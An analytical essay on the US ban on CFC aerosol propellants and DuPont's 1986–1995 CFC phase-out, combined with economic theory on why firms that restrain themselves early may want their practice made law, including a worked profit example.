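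The announcement did not persuade the CPSC either. About three weeks later, on 10 July 1975, it rejected the petition for a ban because, according to NJIT's timeline, there was insufficient evidence that CFCs harmed ozone. The commission granted the petition in November 1976, two months after the Academy's report. The report estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2–20%. It also advised that waiting two more years would do little harm, but federal agencies began announcing restrictions within a month of its release.

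SC Johnson had more influence on other companies. Maxwell and Briscoe report that national media crowded its news conference and that other large consumer-goods firms followed its example. They also say the market moved faster than the political system, and attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure. So, as with microbeads, SC Johnson and the firms that followed it were responding to the same public. Still, a large manufacturer's public statement that it could do without CFCs must have made it harder for others to keep using them, though nobody has measured by how much.

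### How far sprays had changed before the ban

According to the best figures, from the Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), CFC releases from American aerosols fell 41% before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

SC Johnson's own products can explain only a small part of the fall in releases. If more than 90% of the gas went into personal products such as hair sprays and deodorants, all other sprays, from every manufacturer, accounted for less than about 51 million pounds in 1973. Releases fell by 211 million pounds, so even if all those other sprays had lost their CFCs, at least three quarters of the fall would have had to come from personal products. As far as the record shows, SC Johnson was not a major American seller of these.

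The timing of the fall also makes it hard to credit any one firm. Resources reports that world use of CFCs dropped by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, all of it in the United States. That would be about 250 million pounds in a single year, based on the task force's figure of 1.7 billion pounds for world production in 1973, and it is more than the EPA's figure for the entire four-year fall in aerosols. Unless one of the estimates is badly off, other uses of CFCs must have shrunk as well. Resources attributes the drop to bad publicity, but that is unlikely to have put people off refrigerators, so the recession probably played a part.

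Singer (2023) states in the encyclopedia article *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* that about 97% of aerosol sprays used CFCs at the time of the ban. That cannot be right. The task force put the share at 50–60% of cans in 1975. In May 1977 the CPSC expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year, and said that most other aerosols used different propellants. The highest estimate from the time, about 80%, came from a witness who gave no source (Nevada Legislature, *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975).

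The federal estimates also agree with the EPA's figures for releases. At the midpoint of each range, the number of CFC cans fell 39%, from about 1.65 billion a year to about 1 billion. Singer's article itself reports a drop of 38–41% between 1973 and 1977, which makes the 97% figure even harder to believe. That figure may be a garbled version of the share of remaining use that the ban removed, which the EPA later put at about 95%.

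### What the ban covered

The FDA, the EPA and the CPSC announced the ban on 17 March 1978. It took effect in three steps:

- From 15 October 1978 nobody could make CFCs for use as an aerosol propellant.
- From 15 December 1978 nobody could fill cans with them.
- From 15 April 1979 nobody could ship the finished products across state lines, although shops could sell what they already had.

The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, including asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides, and sprays for maintaining aircraft and cleaning electrical equipment. They also regulated CFCs only as propellants. Manufacturers could still use them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

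In its final rule, included in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), the FDA responded to the objection that the agencies were acting too soon. The American Chemical Society complained that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection" and called this a dangerous precedent. The FDA replied that the law did not require it to wait for actual injury and that several parts of the atmospheric models had passed tests. It also judged that alternatives existed and that any inconvenience was small compared with the risk. Millions of shoppers were already buying those alternatives, which must have made the argument easier to win.

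This codified existing practice in a sense, but the aerosol industry was much less unanimous than baby-bottle makers were when the FDA acted on BPA. A third to a half of cans still contained CFCs in 1977, and their manufacturers had to change. The EPA expected the industry to lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, while consumers would save between $58 million and $240 million a year on cheaper sprays. The firms that had already switched had presumably paid their share of those costs.

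A large part of the fall in aerosol CFC use came before the federal ban, as consumers and firms changed on their own. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) nonetheless credits the ban with cutting CFC use in aerosols by about 95% and eliminating nearly half of all American CFC consumption. Some of the later voluntary changes were a response to the coming law, since the agencies had announced their plans in late 1976 and the FDA had required warning labels from October 1977. A federal ban around 1978 or 1979 would still have been likely without SC Johnson, because Oregon's ban, the Academy's report and the fall in demand would still have happened.

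### What continued elsewhere

Most European governments rejected the American approach, and producers such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. Sweden, however, planned to begin its own ban in June 1979, Canada had secured voluntary cuts and was preparing regulations, and the Netherlands required labels. Americans had accounted for about half of world use, so the fall in their aerosol use was a large gain for the atmosphere. But refrigeration, foams and solvents used more CFCs every year, and by 1985 total American consumption had passed its pre-1974 level.

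## Why a firm may want its own practice made law: the economic theory

SC Johnson had already stopped using CFCs in its American spray cans when the federal ban took effect, so the ban cost it little, while rivals that still used the gas had to switch. Any firm that restrains itself early is in this position if a law follows, whether or not it planned to be. Economists have asked when such a law makes the firm richer, and whether a firm might restrain itself in order to bring about the law.

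### From coal wages to a general theory

The idea goes back to the Pennington case, an antitrust lawsuit in which litigants alleged that a large American coal producer had encouraged the miners' union to drive up wages. Williamson (1968), in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, explained why an employer might want higher wages. Large mines relied on machinery and small ones on labour, so a wage increase raised the small mines' costs more. Suppose a large mine needs one hour of work to produce a ton of coal and a small mine needs three. If the hourly wage rises by a dollar, a ton costs the large mine one dollar more and the small mine three dollars more. If the small mines then cut production and the price of coal rises by two dollars a ton, the large mine earns a dollar more on each ton it sells.

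Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned this into a general theory. They compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors close, then raises prices. The predator loses money immediately for a gain that may never come. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, because competitors with higher costs soon produce less, and it can be profitable even if none of them closes. The strategy needs no large cash reserve and is often hard to reverse, so the threat is more believable. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

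Their model has one large firm, the leader, and many small rivals. Each rival produces until its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) reaches the market price, and the leader sells to the buyers who remain. When a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, they produce less at any given price, so the leader can sell its old quantity for more. The leader is sure to gain if

Δ*p* > Δ*c*, with its sales held constant,

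where Δ*p* is the rise in the price at which it can still sell that quantity and Δ*c* is the rise in its own average cost. It may then do better still by selling a little less at a higher price.

How far the price rises depends on the buyers and the rivals. In the fuller model of Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, which a journal published in 1987, the condition works out for small changes as

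Δ*p* = Δ*m* ÷ (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*) × *η*)).

Here Δ*m* is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost and *σ* is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by *ε*% and rivals raise their output by *η*%. If buyers cannot easily do without the product, *ε* is small and most of the rivals' extra cost ends up in the price. If buyers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the leader gains nothing.

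### A worked example

A leading firm sells 100 units at a price of 10. Each unit costs 7 to make, so the firm earns a profit of 300. It then gives up a harmful ingredient, which raises its unit cost to 8. Its rivals keep using the ingredient, the price stays at 10, and the firm's profit falls to 200.

Now a law bans the ingredient for everyone. The leader already complies, so its unit cost stays at 8, but the law adds 3 to the rivals' costs. The market price rises to 12, the leader loses a few customers, and it sells 95 units.

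| Situation | Price | Leader's unit cost | Units sold | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10 | 7 | 100 | 300 |
| Leader's restraint alone | 10 | 8 | 100 | 200 |
| Law, with a large price rise | 12 | 8 | 95 | 380 |
| Law, with a small price rise | 10.50 | 8 | 100 | 250 |

The price rise in the third row is about what the formula gives if the leader has half the market, *ε* is 0.5 and *η* is 1.5. The price then rises by three fifths of the rivals' extra cost, and the leader could sell its old 100 units at about 11.80, which would also earn it 380.

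In the last row the price rises by only 0.50, perhaps because foreign producers outside the law's reach supply much of the market. The leader's own cost has risen by 1 since the start, so it earns less than it did before it restrained itself. No firm would give up the ingredient to get that law, but a firm that has already given it up and cannot easily go back still earns 50 more with the law than without it. So a first mover's support for a law does not show that it restrained itself to get the law. It may have acted for some other reason and then wanted its competitors to bear the same cost.

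The leader can gain from a rule without a cost advantage if the rival it fears has not yet entered the market. Denicolò gives an example, scaled up here to whole numbers. A newcomer must spend 100 to enter. Without a rule, it would enter, and it and the leader would each earn 111 from sales. With a rule that raises both firms' costs equally, the newcomer would earn only 85, so it stays out, and the leader earns 191 as the only seller. *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry* similarly finds, for Williamson's problem, that wages can keep a newcomer out even when both firms use the same technology.

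Salop and Scheffman show that if entry is blocked and a rule raises the cost of the last unit by much more than the average cost, the price can rise enough to increase small firms' profits too. The whole industry may then welcome the rule while its customers pay for it, so an industry's unanimous support does not prove that a rule is harmless.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can hardly ask a legislature to raise its competitors' costs, so it helps to have allies who can offer a better reason for the rule. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this after 1976, while reviewing proposed federal regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He had expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some feared losing them.

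In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to show how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove legal competition for a day. The two groups need not meet or even approve of each other.

Such coalitions succeed partly because the Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, while the bootleggers provide money. Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither is enough alone. The Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to enforce the rule that protects them. Officials, in turn, like simple rules that apply to everyone, because they are easier to administer and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

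The bootleggers care most about the details. They want a ban on Sunday sales, whereas some Baptists would also like a ban on Sunday drinking, which would ruin the bootleggers' business. Yandle's main American example is a 1977 clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which take sulphur out of the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, since power companies no longer had much reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on sulphur emissions would have let each plant choose whichever was cheaper, scrubbers or cleaner coal.

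Yandle's other example is weaker. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own, reported an 81% rise in quarterly profits. According to a press report Yandle quotes, the company also paid biologists to look for owl habitat outside its own land. But he does not show that Weyerhaeuser brought about the restrictions. Almost any rule makes somebody richer, so it is easy to pick out a beneficiary afterwards and call it a bootlegger.

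The theory is most useful for predicting which version of a rule will pass. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former American regulator's retrospective on Yandle's idea, concludes that these coalitions are universal but that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations. A firm that wants a particular rule may have to wait for an administration that favours its moral argument.

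### Restraint to keep the law away

Other firms restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding a law altogether. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that consumers who want a regulation must spend time and money learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. Consumers will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 20, so the public will campaign. If the industry first cleans up enough to provide 31 of that benefit, a law would add only 19, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firms then pay for only part of the clean-up that the law would have required. In most models of this kind, an established business scares off a challenger, but here the industry makes its challenger, the public, better off and so less inclined to fight.

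Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups. This fits the theory, though people who join such groups may also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbours, which would have the same effect without the threat of regulation.

Pre-emption works best when most of the industry takes part. If one firm stops polluting and nine continue, the public still has good reason to campaign for a law. If the one firm's restraint does prevent a law, the other nine benefit without paying for it. A trade association can solve this by getting its members to act together, so pre-emption seems more likely to produce an industry code than a lone first mover.

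### Restraint that shows officials the cost

A firm may restrain itself to bring about a law. In Denicolò's model, officials will require a cleaner technology only if it is cheap, and at first they suspect it is expensive. A firm can convince them that it is cheap by adopting it early.

Early adoption costs the firm less if the technology really is cheap, and this difference makes the signal informative. What follows depends on how much the firm values the profits it would earn under the law:

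- If those profits matter little, nobody adopts the technology early, even if it is cheap. The public may then miss a law that would have been worth having.
- If they matter moderately, the firm adopts early only when the technology is cheap. Officials draw the right conclusion and pass the law.
- If they matter a great deal, the firm sometimes adopts early even when the technology is expensive, because the law would still repay it. Officials can no longer be sure what they are seeing, so they pass the law only some of the time, and occasionally require something that costs more than it is worth. In another possible outcome of this case, nobody moves early and officials never regulate.

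In the worked example, the leader loses 100 for every year it waits for the law and gains 80 for every year under it, so it breaks even only if the law lasts at least 1.25 times as long as the wait. If the wait is five years, the law must last 6.25 years, or longer once interest is counted. A firm in a market that changes quickly has less reason to restrain itself on these grounds, because its product may be obsolete before it recovers the loss.

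Denicolò admits the conditions are restrictive. Officials must be uncertain about the cost, willing to change their minds and able to see what the firm has done. The model also assumes officials want only the public good, though Yandle gives several reasons to doubt this.

### What a first mover does when a bill appears

All of these theories can explain why a firm moved early, but they make different predictions about what it will do next. The last row of the table covers firms that restrain themselves because customers will pay more for the result.

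| Reason for restraint | Expected response to a bill | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Supports it, asks for its own practice as the standard, and resists exemptions for rivals | A cost advantage, such as a patent |
| Signalling | Supports it and shows officials what compliance cost | Acted while officials still thought compliance expensive |
| Pre-emption | Opposes it, or seeks a weaker one, and cites voluntary action as the reason | Acted with the rest of the industry, as the threat grew |
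| Customers' preferences | Shows little enthusiasm, since a law would take away its distinction | Advertises its restraint and charges more |

Raising rivals' costs and signalling lead to much the same lobbying, because signalling is one way of raising rivals' costs. But a firm that only wants to burden its competitors can lobby first and change its own conduct when the law takes effect, whereas a signalling firm has to bear the cost of restraint in advance, because its restraint is the evidence.

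Arco fits the signalling account well, since it already had its cleaner gasoline when it backed California's rules. Denicolò similarly interprets DuPont's later lobbying against CFCs, since DuPont held patents on substitutes. Volvo fits poorly, because a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have charged them for its patent. If Volvo did give the design away, it made the 1966 Swedish rules cheaper for other carmakers to meet.

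A firm's support for a bill is more informative if the firm offered it while the bill could still have failed. Once a bill is certain to pass, every firm wants it to resemble what the firm already does, even a firm that spent years trying to stop it. When a law follows voluntary action, the firms may still have been trying to pre-empt it. Denicolò notes that the attempt may have failed, or may have got them a weaker law than they would otherwise have faced.

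Opposition can also mislead, because a firm may favour regulation and still fight a particular bill that is badly written or that sets a different standard from the one it has already paid to meet. The clearest evidence of a firm's motives is its position on specific clauses, especially those that would cost it more than its competitors. If it supports those clauses, simple self-interest is a poor explanation, and the firm may believe in the rule.

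### Why a selfish motive does not make a rule bad

Critics often attack a rule by pointing out which company gains from it, as they do when AI companies call for regulation. A company's gain is a good reason to read the rule closely, but it does not show whether the rule is worth having.

In the worked example, the price rises from 10 to 12. With the market shares and elasticities given above, buyers lose roughly 380 compared with the start, rivals lose about 90, and the leader gains 80, so the law costs society a little under 400. Before anyone acted, the industry sold 200 units with the harmful ingredient. The law therefore makes the public better off only if each of those units did more than about 2 worth of damage. This threshold already counts the leader's gain, and the harm per unit does not depend on the leader's motives.

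Salop and Scheffman are more pessimistic about consumers, who always lose in their model when the price rises. But they were studying firms that exclude competitors, so their model contains no pollution, injuries or other harm for the rule to prevent. Their conclusion is right for a rule with no public benefit. Even then, the effect on the economy as a whole is uncertain, since production may shift from high-cost firms to a leader that makes the same thing more cheaply.

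When a firm seeks a rule for selfish reasons, the harm comes mainly from the rule's details. The sulphur law would have done more good if it had set a limit on emissions and let each power company decide how to meet it. A rule that requires the leader's technology gives the leader an advantage with no matching benefit to the public, and if the leader holds the patent, its competitors may have to pay it for a licence to comply. The advantage is smaller if the rule requires a result and allows any method of achieving it, or if the leader must license its patent on reasonable terms.

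A firm that tries to prevent a law is not necessarily doing harm, because its voluntary clean-up may deliver most of the benefit sooner and more cheaply than a statute. *When Firms Self-Regulate* models a firm that restrains itself to avoid regulation. It finds that the public gains if the regulator's only alternative is a compulsory rule, but loses if the regulator chooses to negotiate a voluntary agreement with the firm.

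## DuPont and the CFC phase-out, 1986–1995

In the mid-1970s, DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if they proved harmful, then led the opposition to limits on them. It backed international limits in 1986 but did not announce that it would leave the business until March 1988, after governments had signed a treaty in 1987. It was still making CFCs in 1995. In the more flattering popular version of the story, DuPont introduced CFCs, learned that they were destroying the ozone layer, and gave them up. The journalist Linden sums up the company's role in that version as "the unwitting villain turned hero", and in 1990 the EPA gave DuPont an award for protecting the ozone layer.

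DuPont's 1988 announcement went further than the treaty required, so it was unilateral restraint, though late. It probably brought the complete ban forward by about two years.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974–75 | DuPont promises to stop making CFCs if good evidence shows they are harmful |
| 1980 | DuPont helps to found a lobby against further limits |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits |
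| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses to stop production |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports that ozone is already falling |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces a total phase-out |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London turn the 50% cut into a full phase-out by 2000 |

In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, DuPont invited other CFC producers to study what happened to the gases in the atmosphere. Nineteen companies eventually paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the science and the treaty.

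DuPont made the best-known version of the promise in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, thirteen days after SC Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays. According to the text reprinted in *Du Pont*, a campaign pamphlet hostile to the company, DuPont was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. The advertisement did not define reputable evidence or name anyone to judge it, so DuPont could decide for itself when the condition had been met.

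In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its CFC controls from aerosols to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16%. DuPont helped to organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the plan. The threat of regulation soon passed, as the Academy cut its forecast to 2–4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

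In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and nobody could yet say whether CFCs had caused it. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the drop from American sprays. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of that growth on ozone and found significant losses under almost every assumption. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further. DuPont said so publicly in September 1986, after waiting for the Alliance to announce its change of position.

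In 1986, DuPont supported a ceiling on CFCs. During the treaty talks, the EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, whereas DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol, which about two dozen countries signed in September 1987, fell between the two positions. Signatories agreed to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont supported the treaty but still maintained that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction.

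On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old promise. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). He stood by the promise but saw no reason to act on it, because "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by as much as 6% in winter. Earlier forecasts had put losses of this size well into the future. On 24 March DuPont told the EPA and several members of Congress that its goal was now a total phase-out.

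The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the statement gave no date for ending production, though officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. DuPont had calculated that even if governments completed the Montreal cuts in five years, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," said David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council. DuPont officials visited several senators that day to explain the decision, but not Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

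### What DuPont was giving up

DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs and earned about $600 million a year from them. Falkner puts CFCs at only 2% of the company's total revenue in 1987, with margins below its average.

The margins were thin partly because the American ban on CFC sprays had left U.S. factories with excess capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe found that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade and that DuPont had to give its biggest customers large discounts.

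DuPont hoped to sell two kinds of chemicals in place of CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes them less stable, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they do almost no damage to ozone. Both were harder to make than CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price of CFCs.

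If the old price was $1.50, a kilogram of substitute would cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make and sell for $7.50 to $15. The margin would be between zero and $10.50, and producers also had to recover the hundreds of millions of dollars that new plants cost. The two estimates come from different people, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a chemical company might see a better business in the substitutes than in CFCs.

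No customer would pay such prices while CFCs remained on sale. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". But if the law made CFCs scarce for everyone, most customers would barely notice the difference. If a refrigerator needs one kilogram, a substitute at ten times the old price adds $13.50 to a product that costs several hundred dollars. In the economic model of raising rivals' costs, refrigerator buyers were not sensitive to the price of the gas, so manufacturers could pass on the whole increase as long as their competitors had to pay it too.

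DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. At five times the old CFC price, those sales would bring in up to twice the old revenue, not counting HFCs. The plan depended on governments limiting CFCs but not HCFCs, and on customers wanting a chemical substitute.

### Why DuPont changed course

DuPont said it acted because of the science, and the sequence of events in March 1988 supports this. The panel's report was the only important change known to have occurred between the refusal on 4 March and the announcement on 24 March. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended cutting production, and senior management agreed within a week. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during that week.

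Scientific evidence explains DuPont's action in 1986 less well. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and Steed and McFarland relied on models much like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization. In 1979 DuPont had dismissed all estimates of ozone loss as "a series of uncertain projections". By 1986 it had better production figures, which showed production rising, but it still acted on a kind of evidence it had refused to act on seven years earlier. Falkner adds that the 1988 panel did not settle the question either, and did not call for any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs read the panel's report and continued to defend the Montreal terms.

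In 1986 DuPont's more pressing reason to move was fear of American regulation. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. DuPont knew that a purely American rule could hurt it, because it had lost market share to European companies after the ban on sprays. A treaty would bind the Europeans as well, and it was likely to be milder than anything Congress would pass. DuPont backed the treaty only when American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. This was partly pre-emptive self-regulation, but it was unusual in that DuPont supported an international law to avoid a domestic one.

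The same fear probably played some part in 1988, since bills to go beyond the Montreal cuts were already before Congress. Those bills were also pending on 4 March, when Heckert refused, but the panel's report then made such a bill much more likely to pass, and DuPont's managers knew it.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. In their account, DuPont made the real decision in 1986, when it saw that international regulation could replace a poor business with a better one, and the 1988 announcement only sped up a transition already under way. That would explain why nobody needed to talk about money in March 1988. With most of a $3 billion world market about to disappear by law, Joseph Glass, who ran the division that made CFCs, said "there is a tremendous market potential".

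Several facts count against treating this as a plan. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, which a company expecting to profit from a ban would hardly have done. It revived the work in 1986, too late to have much of a lead when it changed position. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited. An equal percentage cut was also a poor way to burden its big competitors, because European customers could still give up CFC sprays cheaply, while Americans had already done so. DuPont, ICI and the other large firms all stood to gain, and the losers were mostly small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not make the new chemicals.

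So the prospect of better margins probably made the change acceptable to DuPont's managers, without being the reason they began to reconsider.

Another reading is that DuPont served its shareholders throughout and changed its public position on CFCs whenever their interests changed. This fits the company's long resistance, its support for a slow treaty and its continued production afterwards, but it is hard to test. CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could have defended either keeping or dropping them as good for shareholders, and the good publicity from dropping them also had some value. Because this reading would have fitted the opposite decision equally well, it does not explain why DuPont dropped them.

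The last explanation, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire, is wrong, because the basic patents had run out by about 1950, long before anyone suspected harm to the ozone layer. General Motors had patented the chemicals around 1929, when patents lasted seventeen years, after chemists working for it and its refrigerator division identified them as refrigerants. DuPont was its partner in making them. Andersen and colleagues trace the claim about patents to people who denied the science, some of whom said that the producers had invented the theory of ozone depletion to sell replacements. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, gave a sensible version of the argument in 1990. He said that CFCs had no patent protection left and that the treaty gave all the companies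 an equal chance to sell newer and more profitable products. This repeats the argument about profit, and the expiry date adds nothing to it.

### What went wrong with the plan

DuPont moved fast once it had committed itself. Its research programme on substitutes, the largest in the industry, grew from over $30 million in 1988 to over $45 million in 1989. In September 1988 it took steps to produce the HFC refrigerant 134a for a market that used about 40% of the 330,000 tons of CFCs Americans consumed each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. The world's carmakers promised to adopt 134a as soon as it was available, before regulators had approved it. Their promise gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants earlier than the treaty required.

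The electronics industry, however, did not wait for DuPont. It cleaned circuit boards with the solvent CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Manufacturers at first insisted that they could not do without it, and the specifications of their largest customer, the American military, required it. In January 1988, two months before DuPont's announcement, the telephone company AT&T reported that a water-based method cleaned just as well. Other firms redesigned the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, and most of the lost demand never returned to the chemical industry.

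Electronics firms could move quickly because they used the solvent in manufacturing, not in the product itself, and had no close ties to the chemical companies. Refrigerator makers did have such ties and waited for their suppliers. The use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

European spray makers also disappointed the producers, who had offered them HCFC-22 as a replacement that required few changes. SC Johnson and a few other companies chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised this, and the rest of the industry soon switched to hydrocarbons, as American spray makers had in the 1970s. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of HFCs. By 1996 these refrigerators had 90% of the German household market,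 at the expense of the chemical company Hoechst.

Congress also took some of the profit through a windfall profits tax that environmental groups had asked for. When a law restricts supply, prices rise, and without a tax the producers would keep the difference. Maxwell and Briscoe place the tax in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but the EPA chronology dates it to 1989.

The 1990 Act also hurt DuPont by restricting HCFCs. DuPont had argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them and keep customers using CFCs for longer. Congress nevertheless set a 2030 end date for HCFCs, including HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. Parties to the Montreal Protocol added HCFCs to the treaty two years later, though American lobbying won long exemptions for air conditioning in large buildings. HFCs lasted longer, but in 2016 governments agreed to phase them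 down too because they are strong greenhouse gases.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once needed ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar compounds. The other 85% had switched to different technology, contained the gas better or disappeared. A producer that kept 15% of its old volume would have needed nearly seven times the old price to earn the same revenue. This is only a rough guide, because a share of uses is not the same as a share of tonnes, but it suggests that regulation helped the producers less than they had hoped. Falkner goes further and says that the producers never found a solution in which everyone won.

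DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in the United States in 1994, but some customers still needed them. American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and that a shortage would make repairs expensive. The government, which had pressed for a fast phase-out, then asked DuPont to continue for another year. DuPont kept producing CFCs into 1995, so Hoechst, which stopped in 1994, became the first chemical company to give them up. The delay undercuts accounts of DuPont as a hero, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, since DuPont had been ready to stop.

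In an April 1992 advertisement, DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible," but only in the United States and other developed countries. The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries to use them until 2010.

### How much the 1988 announcement added

The announcement did not directly cut emissions. DuPont kept producing CFCs, and stopping alone would have achieved little. In August 1988, the EPA put the Montreal cuts into American law through allowances that companies could trade. If DuPont had stopped production, it could have sold its allowances to another company, which could have made the same CFCs within the legal limit. Governments therefore had to lower that limit for the atmosphere to benefit.

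The American rules of August 1988 still required only a 50% cut in CFCs, five months after DuPont had called a cut of that size inadequate. In early 1989, one day after the European Community decided on a full phase-out, President Bush committed the United States to the same goal, on condition that safe substitutes were available.

Falkner nonetheless considers the announcement the key event in the treaty's development. Governments depended on the chemical industry to tell them what was technically possible, and until March 1988 the industry had told them that a complete phase-out was not. Once the largest producer said it was possible, the others could no longer credibly claim otherwise. The EPA's head, Lee Thomas, called the statement an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could soon be available. A United Nations panel concluded in 1989 that the world could cut the main CFCs by more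 than 95% by 2000. The announcement also gave customers a reason to convert, because companies with billions of dollars of equipment that ran on CFCs now had to worry about future supplies.

It is less clear that other firms acted because DuPont had. Three weeks later, 15 makers of foam food packaging promised to stop using CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. But campaigners had been attacking foam packaging since 1985, and fast-food chains had already told their suppliers to find a substitute. The manufacturers chose an HCFC that DuPont and Allied had recently put on the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, so the pledge also brought DuPont some business.

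Hoechst is a better candidate. In December 1988 it accepted an eventual phase-out, and in April 1989 it set a target of 1995, five years earlier than DuPont's. Falkner describes it as following DuPont's lead, but it had its own reasons. A German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, Greenpeace was campaigning against the company, and CFCs made up only 0.5% of its sales. At the London negotiations in June 1990, the European Community argued for ending CFCs by 1997, which DuPont doubted could be done. The United States and Japan held out for 2000, which the parties adopted.

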